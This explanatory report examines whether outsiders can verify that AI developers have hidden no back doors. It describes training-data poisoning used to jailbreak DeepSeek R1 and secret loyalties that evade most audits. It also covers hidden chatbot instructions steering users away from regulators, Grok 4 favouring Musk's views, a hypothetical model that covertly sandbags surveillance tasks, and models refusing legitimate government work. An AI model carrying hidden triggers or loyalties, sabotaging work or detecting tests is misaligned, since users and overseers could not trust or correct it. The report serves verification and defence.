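# Can outsiders verify that an AI developer has built no hidden access or back doors into its systems?

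## What is hidden access in an AI system, and who would check for it?

Hidden access to an AI system is any undisclosed means by which its developer can observe, change, disable or steer the system while other people rely on it. The best-known kind is the back door, a concealed function that gives access or changes behaviour when a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, activates it. Security engineers have worried about back doors in ordinary software since the 1960s. AI systems have the same problem, with the added difficulty that much of what they do is not written down anywhere a person could read.

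Concern about hidden access has grown as more people depend on AI systems. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites a survey in which 64 per cent of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and describes agencies adopting it for intelligence analysis, software development and military operations. Those agencies mostly buy from a few companies, and each company knows far more about its own system than any customer does. Whether an outside authority (a regulator, government buyer, court or independent auditor) can close that gap depends first on what there is to look for.

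### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers and passes them through a long series of arithmetic operations to produce more text. Those operations use learned numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights are set by a training program rather than written by hand. The program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights so that the model's predictions come closer to the words that actually follow. Developers then train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. This fine-tuning shapes things like tone, refusals and how the model handles politics.

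Banerjee and Aarne contrast AI systems with conventional software, whose developers write explicit instructions. A reviewer reading a conventional program can find the line that opens a network connection at midnight. If training has led an AI model to favour a particular company, that tendency is spread across the same numerical weights that produce grammar and arithmetic, so a reviewer has no equivalent line to find.

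The system also includes a system prompt and serving code, which are separate from the weights. The system prompt is plain-language text, written by the developer or the business deploying the model, that comes before the user's message. Users normally never see it, and it can be changed in seconds without retraining the model. The serving code is the ordinary software that receives the user's message, attaches the system prompt, runs the weights, filters the result and keeps the logs. An update can replace any of these parts, or the app on the user's machine, without changing the product's name.

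### Five forms of hidden access

The simplest form of hidden access is a network path into a running system. In March 2025, security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed one in the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the notice published by the security group AHA!, the dog started a remote-access service called CloudSail every time it booted. The manufacturer, or anyone else with the right key, could take complete control of the robot and use it to enter the network around it. The service was undocumented, and owners had not agreed to it. Unitree cancelled the known key within two days, but the service stayed on the dogs, so a new key would reopen the path. These facts don't establish why the service was there. CloudSail is ordinarily used to control hard-to-reach equipment remotely, and a forgotten maintenance tool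 would look much the same as a deliberate back door.

A malicious update needs no standing connection to the customer's system, because the customer installs it. In July 2025 an intruder got harmful code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that runs inside the Visual Studio Code editor. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (Amazon Web Services, 2025) explains that an access token with overly broad permissions let the intruder add code to the project's public repository, and that the release process then shipped it automatically. A syntax error kept the code from running. Customers who installed the release had not been careless, since it came from the right company through the right channel.

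Undisclosed instructions steer a model through its system prompt or other text that the serving code supplies. Until mid-October 2026, the source code of WhatsApp's help pages contained notes, invisible on screen, for the company's AI support bot. One, on the page about deleting an account, read: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Another was an instruction not to cite data protection law once a user had mentioned lawyers or courts. Dan Saltman, founder of a company that sells tools for deleting social-media content, described the discovery in Saltman (2026), *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*. WhatsApp's spokesman told WIRED, according to InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), that the company wanted its support bots to advise on features and not to give legal advice, and that a bug had exposed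 the notes.

That answer deserves some weight, because instructions that users cannot see are routine in commercial chatbots. Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, reports that Saltman's company read 545 help pages and found 102 hidden blocks on 80 of them, and that most were harmless, such as pointers to other support channels or a note that refunds go through the app store. Two of the notes were newsworthy because they steered people away from a remedy the law gives them, and because outsiders learned of them only through the bug.

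The remaining forms are in the model's weights. A trained-in trigger is a back door that the model has learned. Suppose a small number of training documents pair an odd phrase with an unwanted response. Training adjusts the weights to reproduce that pairing, and the finished model behaves normally until the phrase appears. Banerjee and Aarne describe a real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit the planted text to get past the model's safety restrictions. A developer, who chooses all the training data, would find this far easier than one person outside the company did.

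A trigger can be a combination of cues rather than a single password. In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, a compromised coding assistant writes subtly insecure code only when it detects both signs of an American software project and a second cue, such as a particular company's name. The back door stays dormant during the developer's own tests because the second cue never comes up in them.

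The last form is a secret loyalty, an undisclosed disposition deliberately put into a model to advance the interests of a particular actor, called the principal. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned models of three sizes from the openly available Qwen-2.5 family to take actions favouring a principal under specific conditions and otherwise behave like ordinary models. These were model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw so that researchers can test detection methods on them. Most of the audits that the pair ran failed to expose them.

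### How secret loyalties vary

A back door is defined by how it activates and a secret loyalty by whom it serves, so a model can contain something that is both. To sort out this overlap, Kwon and colleagues (2026) classify secret loyalties along two dimensions in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. In their account, a model might secretly serve a hostile state, a corporation or an executive of the AI company itself.

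One dimension is how broadly the loyalty activates. A narrow loyalty appears only in response to a specific token, password or signal from the environment, while a broad one leads the model to assess every interaction for a chance to help its principal. The other dimension is how broadly the model acts on the loyalty. A narrow loyalty produces one output specified in advance, such as a particular security flaw inserted into code, while a broad one leaves the model to judge what would best serve the principal in each situation.

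Activation and action can each be narrow or broad, independently of the other. A password might unlock open-ended scheming, which combines narrow activation with broad action. Or a model might monitor every conversation for any mention of a rival company and always respond with the same disparaging sentence, which combines broad activation with narrow action. An auditor searching for a password has a definite object to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points to Neural Cleanse, an established detection method that exploits the shortcut a fixed trigger creates in a model's decisions. The method has no such shortcut to recover when a loyalty is always active and depends on the model's own judgement.

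Only some kinds of secret loyalty are known to be feasible. In *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of their paper, Kwon and colleagues write that early work has shown narrow variants to be feasible, and they list the broader ones as an open question. Banerjee and Aarne use the phrase "sophisticated secret loyalties" only for models that need no trigger. They judged that existing models lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but thought that models might gain both in the near future.

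### Grok 4 and the problem of intent

The closest thing to a public case came in July 2025, when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4. Users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word which side it supported (Willison (2025), *Grok*). It answered "Israel", and the visible record of its reasoning included a search for Musk's posts on the subject.

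Grok 4 did not always search for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) notes that it did not do so when asked about the best type of mango. When another user asked the question that called for a one-word answer, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", the model ran several general searches, none of them for Musk's views, and produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

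xAI gave its explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the company wrote, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but knowing that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days before, it had written that a fix to the underlying model was also in the works.

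This behaviour has three possible explanations. Someone might have put a hidden instruction in the prompt, someone might have trained the model to agree with Musk, or the model might have developed the habit by inference from what it had learned about its maker, without anyone intending it. Willison thought the last most likely. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which included an instruction to look for sources representing all parties and did not mention Musk. If the repeated text was complete, this counts against a hidden instruction.

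There is less evidence on whether the behaviour came from deliberate training or arose by accident. It changed depending on whether a question used "you" or "one", which fits xAI's account fairly well, since a model built to spread Musk's opinions would have as much reason to do so under either wording. But clumsy deliberate training can also leave quirks like this. If a prompt did change the behaviour, that would show only that instructions can override the habit, not where it came from. Settling the matter would have required xAI's training data and internal records, which the public did not have.

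Grok 4 was not a demonstrated secret loyalty by Kwon and colleagues' definition, which requires that someone intentionally caused the orientation. They use the episode only to illustrate what undisclosed favouring can look like in a deployed system, "whether deliberate or not". The favouring was also poorly hidden, since the searches appeared in a reasoning record that any user could open. None of this made much difference to a person who asked a political question and got Musk's answer, but intent matters a great deal to an outside authority. The authority might show favouring from a model's answers alone, but it would have to prove intent by other means. A rule against undisclosed favouring is therefore easier to enforce than a rule against secret loyalties.

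### Who runs the model

How much of this a developer could do in practice depends on whose computers run the model. Three arrangements are common. The developer may run the model itself and let customers use it over the internet, which is how most people use chatbots. The customer may receive the weights under contract and run the model on its own computers. Or the developer may publish the weights, so that anyone can download and run a copy.

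| Form of hidden access | Developer hosts | Customer hosts | Weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network path | Inherent: every message reaches the developer's machines | Possible through vendor software or devices that connect outward | Possible only if the code around the weights opens one |
| Malicious update | Possible at any time, without the customer's involvement | Possible when the customer installs an update | Possible when a user downloads a new version |
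| Undisclosed instructions or serving code | Possible | Possible in any vendor software that the customer cannot read | Possible for whoever hosts the copy |
| Trained-in trigger | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Secret loyalty | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The bottom two rows do not change when the model moves to the customer's building, because the trigger or the loyalty is in the weights. The move can make a trigger harder to use, however. Without a connection to the machine, the developer has to deliver the activating phrase by some other route, perhaps in a document that the model will read, or rely on a condition such as a date. A broad secret loyalty needs no further contact from the developer.

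The customer's position improves in the upper rows, though less than ownership might suggest. The Go1's tunnel opened even though the device was in its owner's possession. The Amazon assistant ran on customers' own computers but automatically took its bad update from the official source. Hosting cuts off the developer only to the extent that the customer also controls the connections and decides which updates to accept.

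Publishing a model's weights lets many more people examine them than a private contract does, but it also increases the number of people who could have tampered with the model. Anyone can fine-tune a public model and pass on the altered copy, which is roughly what Lamerton and Roger did for research, and a company that offers a public model as an online service can add its own instructions.

### The developer as suspect and as victim

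So far the developer has mostly been the suspect, but in several of the cases above it was the victim. An intruder used Amazon's release process, and an outsider seeded DeepSeek's training data. Banerjee and Aarne write mainly about developers as victims of foreign states, insiders and others. They recommend access controls, tamper-proof logs, insider-threat programmes and intelligence sharing between companies and government. These measures depend on a developer who wants to find the back door. If the developer planted it, an outside authority that checked the logs would be relying on the suspect's own records.

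Outsiders can find it almost impossible to tell whether a company changed its own model deliberately or an employee did so without permission. In May 2025 an earlier version of Grok began raising "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball and video games. Newsday (2025) reported that Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, inferred from the near-identical answers that someone had hard-coded the response. xAI confirmed that a person was behind it, saying that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and circumvented the company's review process. It had also blamed an employee in February, after an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump came to light. Both accounts may well be true, but the public had only the company's word for them, and a company caught steering its own model would have good reason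 to give the same explanation.

Executives don't fit neatly into these categories. A chief executive who orders a secret loyalty without the board's knowledge is an insider attacking the company, but to outsiders, that executive is also acting as the company. Because of this risk, Kwon and colleagues advise developers not to trust anyone by default with access to the training process, including executives.

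### What it would mean to verify

Outside authorities have different interests in checking for hidden access. A regulator acts for the public, a court needs evidence about a particular dispute, and an auditor usually works for whoever pays. A government buyer may itself be the accuser, as when the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a supply chain risk. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reported that a California judge ruled the designation unlawful in August 2026.

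What examiners can learn depends on the access they get. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also study the weights and the computations inside the model. Even white-box access would not reveal a CloudSail-style tunnel, because the tunnel is in the surrounding software. Finding it requires access to code, machines and network traffic.

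Verification here consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumptions on which the evidence rests. Amazon's response to its bad update is a simple example. Along with its warning, the company published a hash of version 1.84.0, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. A customer can compute the hash of an installed file and compare the two. The claim is that the installed file is the compromised release, the evidence is the match, and the assumptions are that Amazon published the correct hash and that nobody can construct a different file with the same one. These assumptions are modest, but so is the claim, because a matching hash identifies a file without showing whether its contents are safe.

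Claims about steering are harder to verify. After the May 2025 incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts so that outsiders could read every change. The published prompt is evidence that no instruction tells Grok to favour Musk, but only if it is the prompt actually in use and the serving code adds nothing to it. Even then, the evidence covers only instructions, and Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions without any known instruction to do so.

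Testing cannot prove the broadest claim, that a system contains no hidden access of any kind, because a back door may open only under a condition that nobody tried. An outside authority can get further by splitting this claim into narrower ones, about which file is running, which connections the machine makes, or which data went into training, and asking who supplied the evidence for each. If the developer supplied it, the conclusion assumes that the developer is honest.

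## What happened when the Pentagon said Anthropic could sabotage its own model?

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. One of its stated reasons was that Claude might contain back doors. Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes, and the courts reached opposite results within a month. The cases left a public record of what a developer can do to a system once a customer is running it, which usually stays private.

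### Two restrictions and an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes several ways Anthropic limited what people could do with its models. Anthropic trained them to follow certain values. On the commercial version, it also ran safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a weaker safeguard that recorded a risk score for each prompt but could not change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

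Anthropic also had a usage policy, which listed things that customers agreed not to do. The version for defence work allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. The policy was purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. Claude's training might still have led it to refuse a prohibited request, which became important in the second court.

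These terms did not worry the department at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. That autumn, in talks about a new deployment, it asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

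On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation on social media. Hegseth also barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that this ban had no statutory basis.

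### The Michael memorandum

The department wrote down its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal determination a day later. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its "redlines". He also warned of "drift", meaning that the model could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He wrote that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

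These are two different allegations. To switch Claude off mid-operation, the developer would need a live connection to the machine that runs it or some other way to access it. A hidden bias or a back door could be in the weights from delivery and need no connection. Michael gave no technical evidence for either allegation, and Lin found nothing in the government's record that described, "even at a high level", how the supposed back doors would work.

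Most of the memorandum concerned Anthropic's conduct. According to Michael, the risk rose when the company insisted on its terms, rose again when it sought an "approval role" in operational decisions, and rose further when it took an "increasingly hostile" line in the press and its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active operations. The evidence for these points was thin. Michael later explained that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a redline. This was an offer to relax the policy case by case, though a commander would have good reason to dislike the arrangement. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other control over operations.

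An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor the question about active operations. It is unclear from the record whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job or objected to the job itself. Michael identified no step by Anthropic to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

### What the record established about access

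Anthropic answered the technical allegations mainly through a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He stated that Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or to a main contractor. After that, he said, the model does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the department's prompts. He added that Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model as a software company patches a program, and has to train a new model to replace it.

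The department and outside cloud providers then carry out security testing and their own evaluations of each new model before they approve it. The evaluators send prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the model's answers with those of people and with established baselines. Anthropic responds to their feedback and requests but neither performs nor supervises the tests.

All of this came from an executive of the accused company, which would ordinarily be a reason for caution, but the department's response makes the claims about access persuasive. The department controlled the systems on which Claude ran and had a strong incentive to contradict Ramasamy. It was also auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it never claimed to have found any. In the end it did not dispute that Anthropic lacked access to deployed models. Such an admission from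 a hostile and well-placed customer is better evidence than the developer's own word, but few outside authorities will ever have one to rely on.

The court did not examine Claude, however. Lin decided the case by summary judgment, which settles a lawsuit without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about the facts that matter. When she called Anthropic's lack of access undisputed, she meant that the government had offered no evidence against it. That is a sound basis for a ruling. The lack of opposing evidence is also fairly good evidence that a claim is true if the government could have checked it, but weaker evidence if neither side knew how to check it.

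A static model can still contain a trigger that somebody trained into it before delivery. Ramasamy's account rules out the remote shutdown that Michael feared, but the customer would still have to rely on the tests to detect hidden biases.

### From live interference to a poisoned update

The government changed its argument during the litigation. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off the department's use of Claude before or during a military operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that the department feared Anthropic would deliver an updated model it had "poisoned" beforehand, secretly altering the model's behaviour to reflect the company's moral and policy judgements. Real-time access, they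 wrote, was not the department's "true concern".

Lin treated the change as a sign of pretext, and the timing does look bad for the department. If it had feared a remote shutdown, it would presumably have found out whether one was possible before announcing the designation. But the later argument could still be sound, and the allegation about a poisoned update is much harder to answer than the one about a remote switch.

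A new model is harder to check than an update to a conventional program, where a reviewer can read the lines that changed. A newly trained Claude comes with no such list of changes, and years of good behaviour by earlier versions are weak evidence of what is in the new one. The customer has to test again from the beginning and confirm that the version it tested is the one it installs. The developer cannot quietly patch a running model, which is reassuring, but this also means that every improvement arrives as a complete replacement.

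Suppose Anthropic wanted to enforce its red line on surveillance covertly. It could train a future model to recognise signs of mass surveillance of Americans and do that work slightly badly, missing some matches and adding some false ones, while performing well on everything else. Under the definitions used here, the model would have a secret loyalty to Anthropic. Nobody produced evidence that Anthropic had done this or planned to, but the department argued that it would struggle to detect such training.

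Lin answered that the department already tested each model before deployment, in the scenarios where it planned to use the model, and had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a planted vulnerability. Lin added that the department decided when to adopt any future model, so a worry about such models could not justify acting in March without first hearing from the company.

The second answer is convincing on urgency, which was the legal point at issue, but it is less reassuring as security advice. A department that refuses every new version avoids any new sabotage, but it keeps an ageing model while its adversaries move on to better ones.

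The first answer depends on who had the burden of proof. The department had run the tests and chose not to dispute them, which counted against it in court. Outside court, there is some reason to doubt that such tests are enough, since most of Lamerton and Roger's audits failed to expose loyalties they had planted themselves. Testing on realistic tasks should be better at catching a model that sabotages those same tasks, provided the testers can recognize good work. It would be much worse at catching a model that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger that nobody thought to include. The record therefore does not show that future versions of Claude would be safe, or give any particular reason to think they would not be.

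### Why distrust was not enough for Judge Lin

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all of its claims. The statute in her case, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, stems from Congress's concern in 2010 that a globalised technology industry had left the military open to attack through its suppliers. It defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it, or otherwise subvert it. The department's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

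Michael had argued that restrictive contract terms gave Anthropic an "operational veto" and so met this definition. Lin disagreed, because the statute is aimed at covert acts and hacks, and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The department also argued, as a fallback, that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found no "articulable basis" for suspecting a covert attack in the fact that Anthropic had insisted on two restrictions and one of its employees had questioned one use of Claude.

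The government had also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin reasoned that many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update, so this possibility did not set Anthropic apart. The remaining difference was that Anthropic had argued with the department in public. If that were enough, she reasoned, the Secretary could designate any supplier he found too difficult to trust, and the limits Congress had written into the statute would have no effect.

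She also doubted that the department believed its own account. The government dealt with Anthropic in ways that would be unusual for a suspected saboteur. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed collaborating with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model.

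The department also failed to follow required procedures. Regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the department used one by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The statute also required it to consider less intrusive measures, and Lin found only boilerplate statements that none were available. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a hearing before acting. Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026), writing for the law firm Jones Walker, noted that she entered final judgment and vacated the designation. The department could still use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

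### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion

The second case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress requires challenges under that section to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic needed two lawsuits. On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the department in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The court was not reviewing Lin's decision, and it considered a broader statute than the one in her case.

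| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, malicious introduction of unwanted function, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious introduction of unwanted function, extraction of data, or other manipulation |
| Effect on the system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade it | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate it |
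| Result for Anthropic | Won on 27 August; designation vacated | Lost on 25 September; exclusion upheld |

The change from "subvert" to "manipulate" matters as much as the change from "an adversary" to "any person". Subversion implies ill will, but a supplier can manipulate its product's design for reasons it considers good. The majority read the 2018 Act as requiring no bad motive. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain work has shaped the design to deny the customer a function, and it doesn't matter that the company did so openly and on principle.

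Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk of this kind. He pointed out that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would perform as needed. None of these reasons depends on Anthropic having access to a deployed model. The majority also held that a customer cannot use models "trapped in amber", so relying on versions already tested was not a solution.

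Katsas and Lin were describing some of the same events. The refusals that Lin discussed happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw this as an ordinary customer-service matter, which seems fair. But it also seems fair for an official deciding whether to rely on Claude in combat to conclude from the same events that training can make the model refuse a legitimate government user, and that the user finds out when it happens.

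The two courts also differed over why the department had acted. Katsas concluded that the department excluded Anthropic because it had refused an essential contract term, which is a reason a buyer may act on, and not because of its views on AI regulation. Lin had noticed a problem with that explanation. If the department feared secret poisoning regardless of what the contract said, Anthropic's signature on 27 February would not have removed that fear.

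The D.C. Circuit had shown considerable deference from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the department obtained AI during a military conflict. In the same order, the judges asked the parties to address whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, including through updates. That was the right technical question, but the September ruling was not based on a finding that Anthropic had planted anything or was likely to.

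Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the definition of supply chain risk. Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*, reported that she had described the department's actions as "spectacular overreach" at the oral argument in May. The case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but that was the majority's position, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not".

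On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In mid-November the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing and recorded no decision on the petition. Unless the court changes its ruling, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems, even though Lin struck down the other designation.

### Open refusals and hidden ones

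Much of the dispute was about whether a supplier or an elected government should decide how the military uses AI, not about hidden access. Inspecting Claude's weights would not have settled that question. Anthropic named the two uses it would not permit, wrote the restrictions into a contract and defended them in the press. The department knew what it was being refused and could buy from another supplier.

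The department's best argument links Anthropic's open refusal to the possibility of a hidden one in its model. Anthropic describes its values as the reason the company exists, and it deliberately trains values into Claude. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Amodei explained that this training gives the model an "identity, character, values, and personality". A customer can read the published principles and still be unable to predict what the model will do in an unforeseen situation. In a related argument for the America First Policy Institute, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) said that Lin had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Commanders who have to plan around a tool need to know that it will work, and whether a failure would come from malice, principle or over-cautious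 training matters less to them.

That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it falls well short of showing that Anthropic would commit sabotage. Switching suppliers also wouldn't solve the technical problem, because any developer could hide something in its next model, and signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not make that any harder. Anthropic's openness arguably counts in its favour, since a company planning to poison its model would have done better to accept the clause, collect the money and say nothing.

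Treating stated objections as evidence of hidden ones can also leave the department knowing less about the models it buys. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. If raising them can lead to a supply chain designation, more vendors will keep quiet, including any that have something to hide.

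## Can testing a model's answers reveal a hidden trigger or loyalty?

Any customer can test a model on realistic tasks without the developer's help, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and this works well against crude tampering. Banerjee and Aarne rate broad political bias as the least worrying way to subvert a model, because standard evaluations catch it fairly easily. A model that favours one government in every answer will do so in the tested answers too. A trigger or a narrow loyalty affects only a few answers, so whether the auditor finds it depends largely on how many answers they read and how they chose them.

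### What a clean result means

An auditor who tests a model on n inputs, chosen independently and at random, and sees no misbehaviour can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3/n. If the model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that all n tests come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

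Ten thousand clean tests give a bound of 0.03 per cent. A service handling a million conversations a day could still produce 300 bad ones daily and stay within that bound. The bound also covers only inputs like those tested. The rule works for subgroups, but n is then the number of tests within the subgroup. If 100 of the 10,000 tests concerned Taiwan, the bound for questions about Taiwan is 3 per cent. If none did, the tests give no bound for those questions.

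When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. The same question applies to tests of models, since a test counts as clean whenever nobody notices a problem. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario of a compromised coding assistant, the attackers keep the rate of planted flaws within the normal range for AI-written code. A single flaw therefore proves nothing, and the auditor has to detect a slightly raised rate. By a standard calculation, distinguishing a flaw rate of 2.5 per cent from one of 2 per cent takes about 14,000 samples from each of two models, one of which the auditor must already trust.

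### The odds of guessing a trigger

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 50,000⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁸, possible four-token sequences. An auditor who tried a million of them every second would need nearly 200,000 years to try them all. This vocabulary size is realistic, since the models in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) had vocabularies of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens. The largest of these allows about 5 × 10²⁰ four-token sequences.

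Real searches should do better than this, because an auditor can try likely phrases first and an attacker may choose one that is easy to guess. But an attacker can just as easily choose a six-token phrase, or a combination of circumstances that no list of phrases would include.

A model can have a failure rate below the 0.03 per cent bound and still contain an undiscovered trigger. Its failure rate in ordinary use might be zero for years and then 100 per cent on the day somebody sends the trigger phrase. The rule of three is more useful in medicine than to a customer worried about sabotage, because a drug's side effects don't depend on a signal from the manufacturer.

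A defender can check each answer as the model gives it instead of trying to guess the trigger, because an attacker has to supply the trigger to use it. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) studies this approach for models that sort text into categories. The defender asks for a reason or quoted evidence with every answer, then decides whether to accept the answer or send it for review. The paper also warns that a back-doored model can produce a fluent justification for whatever answer the attacker wanted. Even when the check works, it catches the back door only after someone has used it.

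### Volkswagen's defeat device

Testing can also fail because the product detects the test. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during them. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, at up to 40 times the legal standard. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a release from California's air regulator, CARB, put the number of cars at roughly 482,000.

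Regulators already had two routine checks on cars after sale, according to *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* (Yacobucci, 2015). Manufacturers tested their own cars and reported the results, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year in its laboratory. Neither check indicated a problem. Running the same tests more often would not have helped, because a car that cleans up its exhaust whenever it senses a test will pass every time.

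Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the cars by measuring diesel emissions on the road, work they were hired to do by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that they fitted portable instruments to three cars and drove them over five routes in California. One car exceeded the standard for nitrogen oxides by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The third met it on every route except a hilly rural one. When the first two cars ran the certification cycle in a laboratory, both met the standard.

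According to 2019 slides from CAFEE, the university's emissions centre, the two dirty cars were a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, and the third car was a BMW X5. The slides list the project award as about $69,000 and state that "serendipity played a major role".

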